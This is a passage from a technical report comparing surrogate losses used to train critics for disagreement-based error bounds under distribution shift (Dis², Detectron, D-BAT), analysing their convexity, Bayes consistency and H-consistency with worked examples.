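$$\ell = \log q, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y} = 1 - q, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = -p_c \quad (c \neq y).$$

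Rosenfeld and Garg attribute this loss to Chuang and colleagues.

Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it lowers $s_y$ and raises the others. However, the derivative for $s_y$ is smallest when the critic confidently agrees with $h$, which is when a large change is most needed. It is only 0.01 at $q = 0.99$, compared with 0.99 at $q = 0.01$, where the critic already disagrees.

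The loss also has no lower limit. On 100 target inputs, a critic that disagrees with $h$ on every input, with $q = 0.01$ each time, has an average loss of −4.6. A second critic that agrees on 99 inputs with $q = 0.99$, but has $\log q = −1,000$ on the last one, has an average loss of −10.0. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the second critic, although it disagrees on only 1% of the inputs.

Chuang and colleagues weighted the penalty for source error and mismatched features 50 times as heavily as disagreement, and checked both on validation data. The check helps, but the weight alone isn't enough, because the total loss has no minimum under any fixed weight if a critic can keep lowering $\log q$ on one target input without changing its source predictions.

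### The D-BAT loss

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a training method called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). For two classes, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two models' labels differ when each is drawn independently from that model's output. For more classes, one version groups all the classes other than $y$ together. If $a$ is the reference model's own probability for $y$, the loss is

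$$\ell = -\log\left[a(1-q) + (1-a)q\right].$$

If $a = 0.5$, the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the critic does, so inputs on which the reference model is completely unsure have no effect on training. Rosenfeld and Garg use the simpler form with $a = 1$, which treats every prediction of $h$ as certain:

$$\ell = -\log(1-q) = \log\left(1 + \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{c \neq y} e^{s_c}}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y} = q, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = -\frac{q\,p_c}{1-q}.$$

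The rest of this section uses this form. For a single input, its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of negated cross-entropy but is $q/(1-q)$ times as long, which is 99 times as long at $q = 0.99$ and 1/99 as long at $q = 0.01$. The D-BAT loss therefore concentrates on inputs where the critic still agrees with $h$. It also can't fall below zero.

The other classes rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the critic tends to settle on whichever was already the runner-up.

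### Disagreement cross-entropy

Ginsberg and colleagues considered negated cross-entropy for Detectron and rejected it as unstable. They instead average the cross-entropy over all the classes that $h$ didn't predict:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y}\log p_c = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y}s_c,$$

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y} = q, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = p_c - \frac{1}{K-1}.$$

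(Their printed formula in terms of logits has the wrong sign on the second term, but their code is correct.)

The loss is lowest when $q$ approaches 0 and the other classes share the probability equally. To see what this adds, let $r_c = p_c/(1-q)$ be the share of the remaining probability that goes to class $c$. Then

$$\ell = -\log(1-q) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y}\log r_c.$$

The first term is the D-BAT loss. The second penalises uneven shares and has a minimum of $\log(K-1)$. This penalty suits the version of Detectron that measures entropy, but it can be large when a critic disagrees confidently.

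For models that don't train by gradient descent, such as random forests, Ginsberg and colleagues make $K-1$ copies of each target input, label each copy with a different class other than $y$, and weight each by $1/(K-1)$. For a model trained on cross-entropy, this gives exactly the loss above.

They also prove that the loss is "valid", meaning that for every agreeing prediction there is some disagreeing prediction with a loss at least as low. All four losses in this section meet this requirement, but it is weak. It compares only the lowest-loss disagreeing prediction with the lowest-loss agreeing one, so many disagreeing predictions can still have a higher loss than agreeing ones.

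### The disagreement logistic loss

Rosenfeld and Garg designed their loss for Dis². It depends only on the gap between the reference class's logit and the mean of the others:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{g}\right), \qquad g = s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y}s_c,$$

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

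Their definition divides the loss by $\log 2$, but they drop this factor in training.

All the other logits rise by the same amount, whatever their current values. If the critic agrees with $h$, then $s_y$ is at least as large as every other logit, and therefore as their mean, so the gap is zero or more and the loss is at least $\log 2$ (about 0.69). Any loss below $\log 2$ therefore guarantees disagreement, however many classes there are.

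The converse is false, because a critic can disagree when one other logit exceeds $s_y$ and the rest are so low that their mean is far below $s_y$.

### The four losses on the same logits

For the leaf from the start of the report, the critic's logits are (2, 1, 0) and both models predict "healthy". The table shows the change in each logit after a small step of gradient descent, divided by the step size.

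| Loss | Healthy | Early blight | Late blight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| D-BAT | −0.67 | +0.49 | +0.18 |
| Disagreement cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| Disagreement logistic | −0.82 | +0.41 | +0.41 |

All four losses move the critic towards disagreement. The D-BAT loss does so mostly by boosting "early blight", the next most likely class, while disagreement cross-entropy gives the largest boost to "late blight", the least likely class.

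The next table gives the losses for three other sets of logits. The first critic narrowly agrees with $h$, the second narrowly disagrees, and the third assigns early blight a probability close to 1.

| Loss | (0.2, 0, 0), agrees | (1, 1.2, −2), disagrees | (2, 8, −8), disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | −0.97 | −0.82 | −6.00 |
| D-BAT | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| Disagreement cross-entropy | 1.17 | 2.22 | 8.00 |
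| Disagreement logistic | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

Every loss is lower for the critic that agrees than for the one that narrowly disagrees. For negated cross-entropy and D-BAT, which depend only on $q$, this can happen only when $q$ is between $1/K$ and 1/2. Both losses are very low for the third critic, as they should be.

The two convex losses are highest for the third critic, although it gives "healthy" a probability of only 0.2%. With disagreement cross-entropy, nearly all of the next training step would shift the critic from "early blight" towards "late blight", which wouldn't change the number of disagreements. This matters most for a restricted critic, such as a linear one, because lowering these unnecessary penalties can reduce the number of disagreements on other inputs.

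### Two classes, convexity and the zero-one loss

With two classes there is only one other class, $c$, so its logit is also the mean of the other logits. Disagreement cross-entropy and the disagreement logistic loss then both equal

$$-\log p_c = \log\left(1 + e^{s_y - s_c}\right),$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy with the label flipped. So does the D-BAT loss, because $1 - q = p_c$. Two of the three datasets in the main Detectron experiments, heart disease and Camelyon17, have two classes, so replacing the loss with either of these alternatives would have made no difference there.

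The losses differ once there are three or more classes:

| Loss | Convex in the logits for $K \geq 3$ | Lower limit | Lowest loss while agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | No (concave) | None | $-\log K$ |
| D-BAT | No | 0 | $\log\frac{K}{K-1}$ |
| Disagreement cross-entropy | Yes | $\log(K-1)$ | $\log K$ |
| Disagreement logistic | Yes | 0 | $\log 2$ |

None of the last three has an upper limit. Negated cross-entropy never exceeds zero.

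In the published version of their paper, Rosenfeld and Garg say that all three earlier losses are non-convex. This is true of negated cross-entropy, which is concave because cross-entropy is convex, and of D-BAT, whose loss is 0.31 at both (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) but 0.86 halfway between them.

Rosenfeld and Garg's criticism is wrong about disagreement cross-entropy. This loss is cross-entropy with a soft label that spreads its weight evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. As a function of the logits, it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex, minus a linear function, so it is convex too. Marchant and colleagues also describe it as convex. The preprint of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper made the criticism only of Chuang and colleagues and of D-BAT, so they introduced the error when they added Ginsberg and colleagues to the list. However, convexity doesn't guarantee that the minimum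 is the critic with the largest discrepancy, and Marchant and colleagues prove that both convex losses can fail in this respect.

Rosenfeld and Garg also object that the earlier losses are not upper bounds on the zero-one loss, which here is 1 when the critic agrees with $h$ and 0 when it disagrees. With such a bound, a low average loss guarantees that the critic rarely agrees with $h$. Negated cross-entropy can't be an upper bound because it is never positive.

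The D-BAT loss, multiplied by a large enough constant, is an upper bound on the 0-1 disagreement loss, which is 1 when the critic agrees with $h$ and 0 otherwise. The constant grows with the number of classes. With 10 classes, a critic that agrees with $h$ can have a D-BAT loss as low as 0.105, so the constant must be about 9.5. With 100 classes, the lowest loss is 0.01 and the constant is about 100. The disagreement logistic loss needs a constant of only 1.44 for any number of classes.

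Disagreement cross-entropy divided by $\log K$ bounds the zero-one loss, but the bound is nearly useless. With 10 classes, even a critic that disagreed perfectly on every input would have an average normalized loss of $\log 9 / \log 10 = 0.95$, which proves only that it agrees on at most 95% of inputs.

Rosenfeld and Garg's bound has a small flaw. They divide the agreement loss by $\log K$ and the disagreement loss by $\log 2$, and state that one minus the sum never exceeds the discrepancy. This can fail with three classes. Suppose a critic gives $y$ a probability of 0.48 and another class 0.50 on every source input. It always disagrees on the source, yet its scaled agreement loss is only 0.67. If it also disagrees on the whole target with almost no loss, the formula gives 0.33, while the true discrepancy is 0. Dividing both losses by $\log 2$ fixes this. They drop both factors in training,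 so the sum they minimise gives a valid bound once divided by $\log 2$.

### How much discrepancy each loss achieves

Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics with three of the losses on all their shifts, using the same random seeds and settings for each. The table gives the average discrepancy.

| Loss | Training inputs | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | 0.356 | 0.169 |
| D-BAT | 0.815 | 0.322 |
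| Disagreement logistic | 0.833 | 0.332 |

Negated cross-entropy did much worse. Using it in Dis² would lower the error bound by about 16 percentage points on average and make the bound less likely to hold. Rosenfeld and Garg attribute this to the loss's concavity. Its small gradient on inputs where the critic confidently agrees probably contributed too.

The choice between the other two matters far less. The disagreement logistic loss was ahead of D-BAT by only one percentage point on held-out inputs. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.009, so the difference is probably real, but it is small compared with the average gap between the Dis² bound and the true error. D-BAT also reached very high discrepancies on some shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest training critics with both losses, choosing between them on one part of the held-out data and measuring the discrepancy on the rest.

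They say that replacing their loss with any of the three earlier ones gave a smaller discrepancy, and they cite this comparison for the results. But the comparison leaves out disagreement cross-entropy, the only other convex loss, so it provides no evidence that their loss is better than that one.

### Training diverse models with D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues used disagreement to train a better model rather than to assess an existing one. Ordinary training tends to find the simplest feature that predicts the labels, even if that feature is useless on the target distribution. Their method, D-BAT, trains one model normally, then a second to predict the source labels correctly while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data from a different distribution.

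In one experiment, each digit from 0 to 9 had its own colour in the training images, so a model could classify the handwritten digits by colour alone. The test digits had random colours. An ordinary network classified 12.3% of them correctly, hardly better than guessing, while the better of two D-BAT models reached 90.2%. If the first model relied on colour, the second could disagree with it and still fit the training labels by learning the shapes. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified case with two binary features, provided the unlabelled data contain combinations of the features that never occur in training.

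The gains on natural images varied. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different one. On OfficeHome, where the visual style changes, it rose only from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the margin of error. Choosing the better of the two models also required labelled validation data, which for the coloured digits had random colours like the test data. Someone with no labels from outside the source would have had no reliable way to choose between the models.

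The target weight $\alpha$ needed careful tuning, with the best values ranging from 0.000001 to 1. Pagliardini and colleagues found that large networks needed smaller weights, because such networks can more easily learn to recognise the unlabelled inputs and disagree on them without learning any new feature of the classes. A small weight also worked better when the unlabelled data resembled the source data, because the first model is mostly right on such data and a large weight teaches the second model to make mistakes.

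## When minimising a surrogate maximises the true discrepancy

Dis² and the related methods need a critic with a large discrepancy, but they train it by minimising a surrogate loss. Marchant and colleagues proved that, with more than two classes, minimising the surrogate can fail to maximise the discrepancy even if data are unlimited and the critic can be any function. They proved this for two of the losses in the previous section, the disagreement logistic loss of Rosenfeld and Garg and the disagreement cross-entropy of Ginsberg and colleagues.

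### Bayes consistency in ordinary classification

Suppose 70% of pathologists would say that a blurry photograph shows early blight, and 30% would call the leaf healthy. A classifier makes the fewest errors on such photographs by predicting "early blight". If it gives early blight a probability of $q$, its average cross-entropy is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Since 0.7 is above 1/2, the classifier that minimises cross-entropy also predicts the more common label. The same happens for any other split of opinion, because the best $q$ always equals the share of pathologists who say "early blight".

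A surrogate is called Bayes consistent if driving it to its optimum over all measurable functions, in practice every possible rule, also drives the true objective to its optimum. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) and *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) established this property for a broad family of convex losses with two classes. Tewari and Bartlett (2007) extended the theory to more classes.

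These proofs usually give a bound on excess error that also applies when the surrogate is only close to its optimum. For cross-entropy with two classes, a classifier whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an error rate within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the minimum. For example, if the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, the error rate is within 10 percentage points of its minimum.

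Some popular losses are not Bayes consistent. The Crammer–Singer loss, used to train support vector machines, is zero only if the correct class outscores every other class by at least 1. Otherwise it is 1 plus the highest other score minus the correct class's score. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all three scores are equal, the average loss is 1. Raising the first score by $t$, up to 1, increases the average loss to $0.4(1-t) + 0.6(1+t) = 1 + 0.2t$. The average loss is therefore lowest when all three scores are equal, which doesn't reveal the most common label.

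Even so, Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) say in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* that this loss often works well in practice. A proof of inconsistency shows that a loss fails for some distributions, which people may not encounter.

### One choice for each input

For the disagreement discrepancy, write $d_\alpha(f) = \alpha\,\epsilon_T(h,f) - \epsilon_S(h,f)$ for the true objective and $L_\alpha(f)$ for the surrogate, the source agreement loss plus $\alpha$ times the target disagreement loss. Marchant and colleagues call the surrogate Bayes consistent if, for all distributions $S$ and $T$ and every sequence of critics $f_1, f_2, \dots$,

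$$L_\alpha(f_n) - \inf_f L_\alpha(f) \to 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sup_f d_\alpha(f) - d_\alpha(f_n) \to 0.$$

Both limits are in probability, because the critics may depend on random training data.

The older theory doesn't apply directly, because it deals with one average over one distribution. Here there are two distributions, and the same critic affects both terms. Density ratios solve this problem by combining the two terms into one integral:

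$$d_\alpha(f) = \int \left[\alpha\,p_T(x) - p_S(x)\right]\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq h(x)\}\,dx = \int \alpha\,p_T(x)\left[1 - r(x)\right]\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq h(x)\}\,dx.$$

(Inputs that never occur in the target have an infinite $r$. They contribute only to the source term, so the critic should agree with $h$ on them.)

An unrestricted critic can choose separately at each input whether to disagree. Disagreeing increases the discrepancy where $r(x) < 1$ and decreases it where $r(x) > 1$, so the best critic disagrees in the first case and agrees in the second. Where $r(x) = 1$, the choice does not affect the discrepancy.

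The surrogate can be rearranged in the same way:

$$L_\alpha(f) = \int \alpha\,p_T(x)\left[r(x)\,\ell_{\text{agr}}(h(x), f(x)) + \ell_{\text{dis}}(h(x), f(x))\right]dx.$$

For each input, an unrestricted critic chooses the logits that minimise $r\,\ell_{\text{agr}} + \ell_{\text{dis}}$. The surrogate can be Bayes consistent only if this choice changes from disagreement to agreement at $r = 1$. Marchant and colleagues instead divide the terms by whichever density is larger, which keeps the weights bounded and leaves the best choice for each input unchanged.

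Their analysis also allows two reference labels for each input, one to agree with on the source and one to disagree with on the target. Detectron, for example, uses the true label for the first and the prediction of $h$ for the second. Where the two labels differ, the critic can satisfy both goals by predicting the first, and both older surrogates lead it to do so. The problem arises only where the labels are the same, which is true of every input when there is a single reference model.

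### Where the older surrogates switch

Let $y = h(x)$ be the class the reference model predicts. Cross-entropy and both older disagreement losses are convex in the logits and treat all classes other than $y$ alike, so at the minimum those classes have equal logits. We set these to 0 and call the remaining logit $u$. The critic then agrees with $h$ if $u > 0$ and disagrees if $u < 0$.

The slope of the loss at the tie, $u = 0$, shows on which side the minimum lies. Cross-entropy contributes $-(K-1)/K$. The disagreement logistic loss contributes $1/2$ and disagreement cross-entropy contributes $1/K$. The total slopes are therefore

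$$-\frac{r(K-1)}{K} + \frac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{r(K-1)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}.$$

If the slope is positive, lowering $u$ reduces the loss, so the best critic disagrees. This happens when

$$r < \frac{K}{2K-2} \quad\text{(Rosenfeld and Garg)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{1}{K-1} \quad\text{(Ginsberg and colleagues)}.$$

With two classes, both switches are at 1, the correct value. With more classes, both are too low, so the critic agrees with $h$ on some inputs where disagreeing would raise the discrepancy. The table shows, for $\alpha = 1$, how many times as common an input must be in the target as in the source before the critic disagrees with $h$ on it.

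| Classes | Best critic | Rosenfeld and Garg | Ginsberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 38 (the leaf classifier) | 1 | 1.95 | 37 |

As the number of classes $K$ grows, the requirement stays below 2 for Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement logistic loss but grows without limit for Ginsberg and colleagues' disagreement cross-entropy. At the tie, cross-entropy pulls the critic towards $y$ with a strength of nearly 1 when there are many classes. The disagreement logistic loss pushes back with a strength of 1/2 for any $K$, while disagreement cross-entropy pushes back with a strength of only $1/K$.

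ODD lowers the switch further because it also multiplies the disagreement loss by $w = 1/(1+r)$. With ten classes and perfect weights, its critic disagrees only on inputs that are at least about 2.5 times as common in the target as in the source. Mishra and Liu intended ODD to discount such inputs, but the discount is larger than the weights alone would produce.

### A two-input example

Suppose there are three classes, $\alpha = 1$, and two possible inputs, A and B. The source has A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The target has each with probability 0.5. The last two columns show the probability that each surrogate's best critic assigns to the reference model's class. The critic splits the remaining probability equally between the other two classes.

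| Input | Source | Target | $r$ | Best choice | Rosenfeld and Garg | Ginsberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Disagree | 0.351 | 0.444 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Agree | 0.468 | 0.545 |

Disagreeing on A alone gives the largest possible discrepancy, 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. But the switches, at 0.75 and 0.5, are below 0.8, so both surrogates lead the critic to agree on A. The critic also agrees on B, so the discrepancy is 0.

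This could make an error bound invalid. If $h$ is wrong on A and right on B, its error is 40% on the source and 50% on the target. With a discrepancy of 0 and unlimited data, Dis² would give an upper bound of 40%.

However, the surrogate is only slightly lower when the critic agrees on A. Disagreeing on A can raise it by as little as about 0.0004 with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, and raises it by at least 0.017 with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss. If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the critic could therefore disagree on A by luck, particularly with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss. The inconsistency concerns what happens as training approaches the exact minimum.

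### How much discrepancy the critic can miss

Marchant and colleagues prove inconsistency through a lower bound on the remaining gap. Let $\lambda$ be the switch for one of the older surrogates. For a small margin $\delta$, they consider the set $X'$ of inputs with

$$\lambda + \delta \le r(x) \le 1 - \delta.$$

On these inputs, the surrogate favours agreement although disagreement would be better. Their theorem states that if either distribution gives $X'$ a positive probability, the critic's discrepancy stays below the maximum by at least a fixed positive amount, even as the surrogate reaches its optimum. More data and a more flexible critic can't remove this gap.

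The number in the printed theorem is too large. It is $\delta/(1-\delta) + \alpha\delta$ whenever $X'$ has positive probability under both distributions, however rare its inputs are. The proof rescales $S$ and $T$ to have total probability 1 on $X'$, which can inflate the gap. In the two-input example, Ginsberg and colleagues' loss with $\delta = 0.2$ would give a gap of at least 0.45, but the true gap is 0.1.

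The gap is still at least $\alpha\delta$ times the target probability of $X'$, a smaller bound, because agreeing on an input $x$ in $X'$ loses $\alpha\,p_T(x)[1 - r(x)]$, which is at least $\alpha\delta\,p_T(x)$. In the same example, this bound is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the true gap. The bound is positive, so both surrogates are still inconsistent.

One can also calculate the gap exactly for an unrestricted critic. If $A$ is the set of inputs with $\lambda < r(x) < 1$, and $T(A)$ and $S(A)$ are its probabilities under $T$ and $S$, the gap is $\alpha\,T(A) - S(A)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap can't exceed $1 - \lambda$ but can come arbitrarily close to it. With ten classes, this limit is 0.44 for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and 0.89 for Ginsberg and colleagues'.

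Large gaps occur when the target concentrates on something already common in the source. Suppose a ten-class model is applied to a target containing only photographs with cluttered backgrounds, which make up 60% of the source. A critic that disagrees on all of them has a discrepancy of 0.4, but $r = 0.6$ is above both switches, so minimising either surrogate gives 0. If cluttered photographs make up 20% of the source, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gives the correct maximum of 0.8, while Ginsberg and colleagues' still gives 0. If they never occur in the source, both losses lead the critic to disagree on all of them, and there is no gap.

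Struminsky and colleagues study this kind of limit for other tasks, including ranking. They build on level-$\eta$ consistency, where $\eta$ is the smallest shortfall that perfect optimisation of the surrogate can guarantee. They show that a surrogate with a positive $\eta$ can sometimes be worth using because learning is faster with it than with a consistent one. The gap in the disagreement discrepancy disappears when one constant changes, so no such trade-off is needed to explain it.

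### Changing one weight removes the inconsistency

Marchant and colleagues propose a different disagreement loss, but the slopes above suggest a simpler repair. At $r = 1$, the disagreement loss should push the critic away from the tie exactly as strongly as cross-entropy pulls it back. For a multiplier $c$ on the disagreement loss, this requires

$$\frac{c}{2} = \frac{K-1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; c = \frac{2(K-1)}{K} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; c = K-1.$$

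The first multiplier applies to Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, and the second applies to the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues. Each moves the switch to $r = 1$ for any number of classes.

In the two-input example, the multipliers are 4/3 and 2. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the critic's probability for the reference model's class on A falls from 0.351 to 0.277, so the critic now disagrees with the reference model there. On B the probability falls from 0.468 to 0.384 but remains the highest of the three. With Ginsberg and colleagues' loss, the new probabilities are 0.286 on A and 0.375 on B. Both critics reach the maximum discrepancy of 0.1.

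With one reference model, the rescaled surrogates are Bayes consistent. For each input, the best logits are unique up to a shared additive constant, and they give the right choice whenever $r \neq 1$. A critic very close to the minimum can therefore make the wrong choice only on inputs that are very rare or have $r$ close to 1, where the mistake has little effect on the discrepancy.

The fault is therefore in the balance between the two losses, not the shape of either. Multiplying the disagreement loss by $c$ has the same effect as training with a target weight of $c\alpha$. The older surrogates already maximise a disagreement discrepancy, but with a target weight of $\lambda\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. Someone running Dis² on ten classes could correct this by changing the training weight from 1 to 1.8, while still measuring the discrepancy with a weight of 1.

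The factors of $1/\log K$ and $1/\log 2$ that Rosenfeld and Garg drop in training also affect this balance. Keeping both would put the switch at

$$r = \frac{K\log K}{(2K-2)\log 2},$$

which is 1.19 for three classes and 1.85 for ten. The critic would then disagree too readily. A scaling chosen to bound the discrepancy therefore doesn't ensure that the surrogate and the discrepancy have the same optimum.

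The wrong weight matters less for Detectron, because Ginsberg and colleagues deliberately made the target weight tiny. With 50,000 source examples and ten classes, an input must be about 450,000 times as common in the target as in the source before the critic disagrees on it, instead of about 50,000 times with the correct weight. Few real inputs are likely to fall between those two ratios. Detectron also compares the target with calibration runs that use the same loss, so a poor weight can reduce its power to detect a shift but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

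Rescaling may not be a good way to train critics in practice. With 100 classes, it multiplies Ginsberg and colleagues' loss by 99, including its penalty for confident disagreement, which could make a linear critic lose agreement on many source inputs.

Favouring disagreement on exactly the right inputs does not make a loss consistent either. With negated cross-entropy as the disagreement loss, each input contributes $(1-r)\log q$ times its target weight, where $q$ is the critic's probability for the reference model's class. This favours disagreement exactly when $r < 1$. But the loss has no lower bound on those inputs, so a critic can drive the total down without disagreeing on most of them.

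### The unrestricted maximum is total variation

Even a Bayes-consistent surrogate leads to a strange result if the critic really is unrestricted. The critic can choose any set of inputs on which to disagree. With $\alpha = 1$, the discrepancy is the target probability of this set minus its source probability. The largest possible value is therefore the total variation distance between $S$ and $T$:

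$$\sup_f \Delta(h,f) = \int \max\{0,\; p_T(x) - p_S(x)\}\,dx = \mathrm{TV}(S,T).$$

In the two-input example, this is 0.1.

The reference model doesn't appear on the right-hand side. An excellent classifier and a useless one have the same maximum discrepancy, because an unrestricted critic can always predict a different class from $h$. The maximum measures how different the inputs are, but not whether the difference affects $h$.

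Total variation is also close to 1 when the distributions barely overlap. A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ can tell source from target with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$, so if the best possible accuracy on equal numbers of laboratory and field photographs were 99%, the total variation would be 0.98. Dis² with an unrestricted critic would then give every classifier, including the leaf classifier, an error bound of at least 98%.

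Such a bound would be valid, because $\Delta(h, y^*)$ can't exceed the total variation either. But it would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg note that their assumption about the truth is meaningful only for a restricted class.

Finite samples add another difficulty. Two samples of photographs rarely share an image, so an unrestricted critic could reach a discrepancy of 1 on the training data with any of these losses, and the position of the switch wouldn't matter. The agreement and disagreement losses conflict only when the critic has to treat different inputs alike.

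### What the guarantee is worth for a restricted critic

The analysis carries over exactly in one restricted case, where the critic sorts inputs into fixed groups, must give the same logits to every input in a group, and can choose each group's logits freely. Each group then acts as a single input, with a density ratio equal to its source probability divided by $\alpha$ times its target probability. The older surrogates switch too early for groups, as they do for inputs, and rescaling them fixes this. The maximum discrepancy is the total variation between the two distributions of groups, which may be far below 1.

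A linear critic resembles this case in that it gives similar logits to inputs with similar features. But it can't set the logits for each region freely, so the guarantee can fail completely, even with two classes, where both older surrogates are Bayes consistent.

For example, let each input be a number $x$, and let $h$ always predict class 1. The critic's logit for class 1 minus its logit for class 2 is $wx$, where $w$ is the only number that training can change. There are three possible inputs:

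| Input $x$ | −1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If $w$ is negative, the critic disagrees with $h$ on the two positive inputs, and the discrepancy is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If $w$ is positive, the critic disagrees only at −1, and the discrepancy is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The best critic in this class therefore has a negative $w$.

Training gives a positive $w$. At $w = 0$, the slope of the surrogate is −0.6, half the difference between the average target input, 0, and the average source input, 1.2. Increasing $w$ therefore lowers the loss, and the minimum is at about $w = 0.12$. The source inputs at 10 have a large influence because disagreeing on them makes cross-entropy about ten times as sensitive to $w$. Minimising a Bayes-consistent surrogate has selected the critic with the smallest discrepancy in the class. More data wouldn't help, and neither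 would random restarts, because the surrogate is convex with only one minimum.

Bayes consistency is therefore relevant to Dis² but does not guarantee its success. Marchant and colleagues defend it as a first step, arguing that a surrogate that fails with unlimited data and flexibility is fundamentally unreliable. The groups example supports this view, because the fault there directly affects a restricted critic. But the linear example shows that a consistent surrogate can also fail, so experiments are needed to determine whether such a surrogate gives linear critics larger discrepancies on real shifts.

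### H-consistency and its limits

$\mathcal{H}$-consistency is the corresponding guarantee for a critic that must come from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. It requires that as the surrogate approaches its best value within the class, the true objective does too. The surrogate in the linear example is not $\mathcal{H}$-consistent.

Most recent work proves a related result called an H-consistency bound. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, give its general form. For a true loss $R$ and a surrogate $L$, both to be minimised, every model $f$ in the class must satisfy

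$$R(f) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_R(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\left(L(f) - L^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_L(\mathcal{H})\right).$$

Here $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ and $L^*(\mathcal{H})$ are the lowest values in the class, and $\Gamma$ is a concave, non-decreasing function with $\Gamma(0) = 0$. Each $M$ is a minimisability gap, the amount by which the best single model does worse than choosing the best model separately for each input.

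For unrestricted models, both gaps are zero, so the bound implies Bayes consistency. For restricted models, the gap on the right-hand side can keep the bound from going to zero even after perfect training. In the linear example, the best critic has a discrepancy of 0.3, but choosing separately for each input would give 0.5, so the true objective has a gap of 0.2. The surrogate has a gap of about 0.49. A bound of this form holds in this example, but it doesn't rule out the critic with a discrepancy of −0.3, so the name "H-consistency bound" can suggest a stronger guarantee than the bound provides.

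Another version, realisable H-consistency, covers only problems that some model in the class solves perfectly. For the disagreement discrepancy with $\alpha = 1$, that model would be a critic that agrees with $h$ everywhere on the source and disagrees with it everywhere on the target. The discrepancy would then be 1 and the Dis² bound at least 100%, so the guarantee would apply only where the bound is uninformative.

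The theory has grown quickly for other tasks. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives H-consistency bounds for linear functions, neural networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted functions. It covers ordinary classification and classification of inputs that an adversary has altered, and proposes using the bounds to choose a surrogate for a given hypothesis class. Mao and colleagues study models that can either predict a label or pass the input to an expert. They find losses that are Bayes consistent, are realisable H-consistent and have H-consistency bounds. In their setting, neither realisable H-consistency nor an H-consistency bound implies the other, although in ordinary classification the bound is the stronger guarantee. Results for one objective therefore may not hold for another, such as the disagreement discrepancy.

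Marchant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) say they study Bayes consistency because H-consistency has not been successfully analysed for modern deep networks. That claim may be too strong. Mao and colleagues' bounds apply to any class that treats the labels alike and can give any label any score at any input, and Mao and colleagues state that common neural networks meet these conditions. The minimisability gaps still limit what such bounds can show.

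The reason is also less relevant to Dis² than to the other methods. Detectron and D-BAT often train whole networks as critics, but the critics in Dis² are linear functions of fixed features or logits. Researchers have studied linear functions in ordinary classification, so the depth of the network that produces the features isn't the main obstacle. A useful guarantee for Dis² would have to show that minimising the surrogate produces a linear critic with nearly the largest discrepancy, even when no linear critic makes the best choice for every input. The three-input example shows that no such guarantee can hold for every distribution, so it would need some assumption about how the source and target features are arranged.

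## A loss proposed as consistent, and a test of the claim

To replace the two inconsistent surrogates, Marchant and colleagues keep cross-entropy as the agreement loss and pair it with a different disagreement loss. Let $q = \sigma(s)_y$ be the critic's probability for the class $y$ that the reference model predicts. The pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{agr}} = -\log q, \qquad \ell_{\text{dis}} = -\log(1-q).$$

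They state a theorem that this surrogate is Bayes consistent for any number of classes. A short calculation shows that the theorem is false for three or more classes, though the loss did well in most of their experiments.

### The same formula as D-BAT

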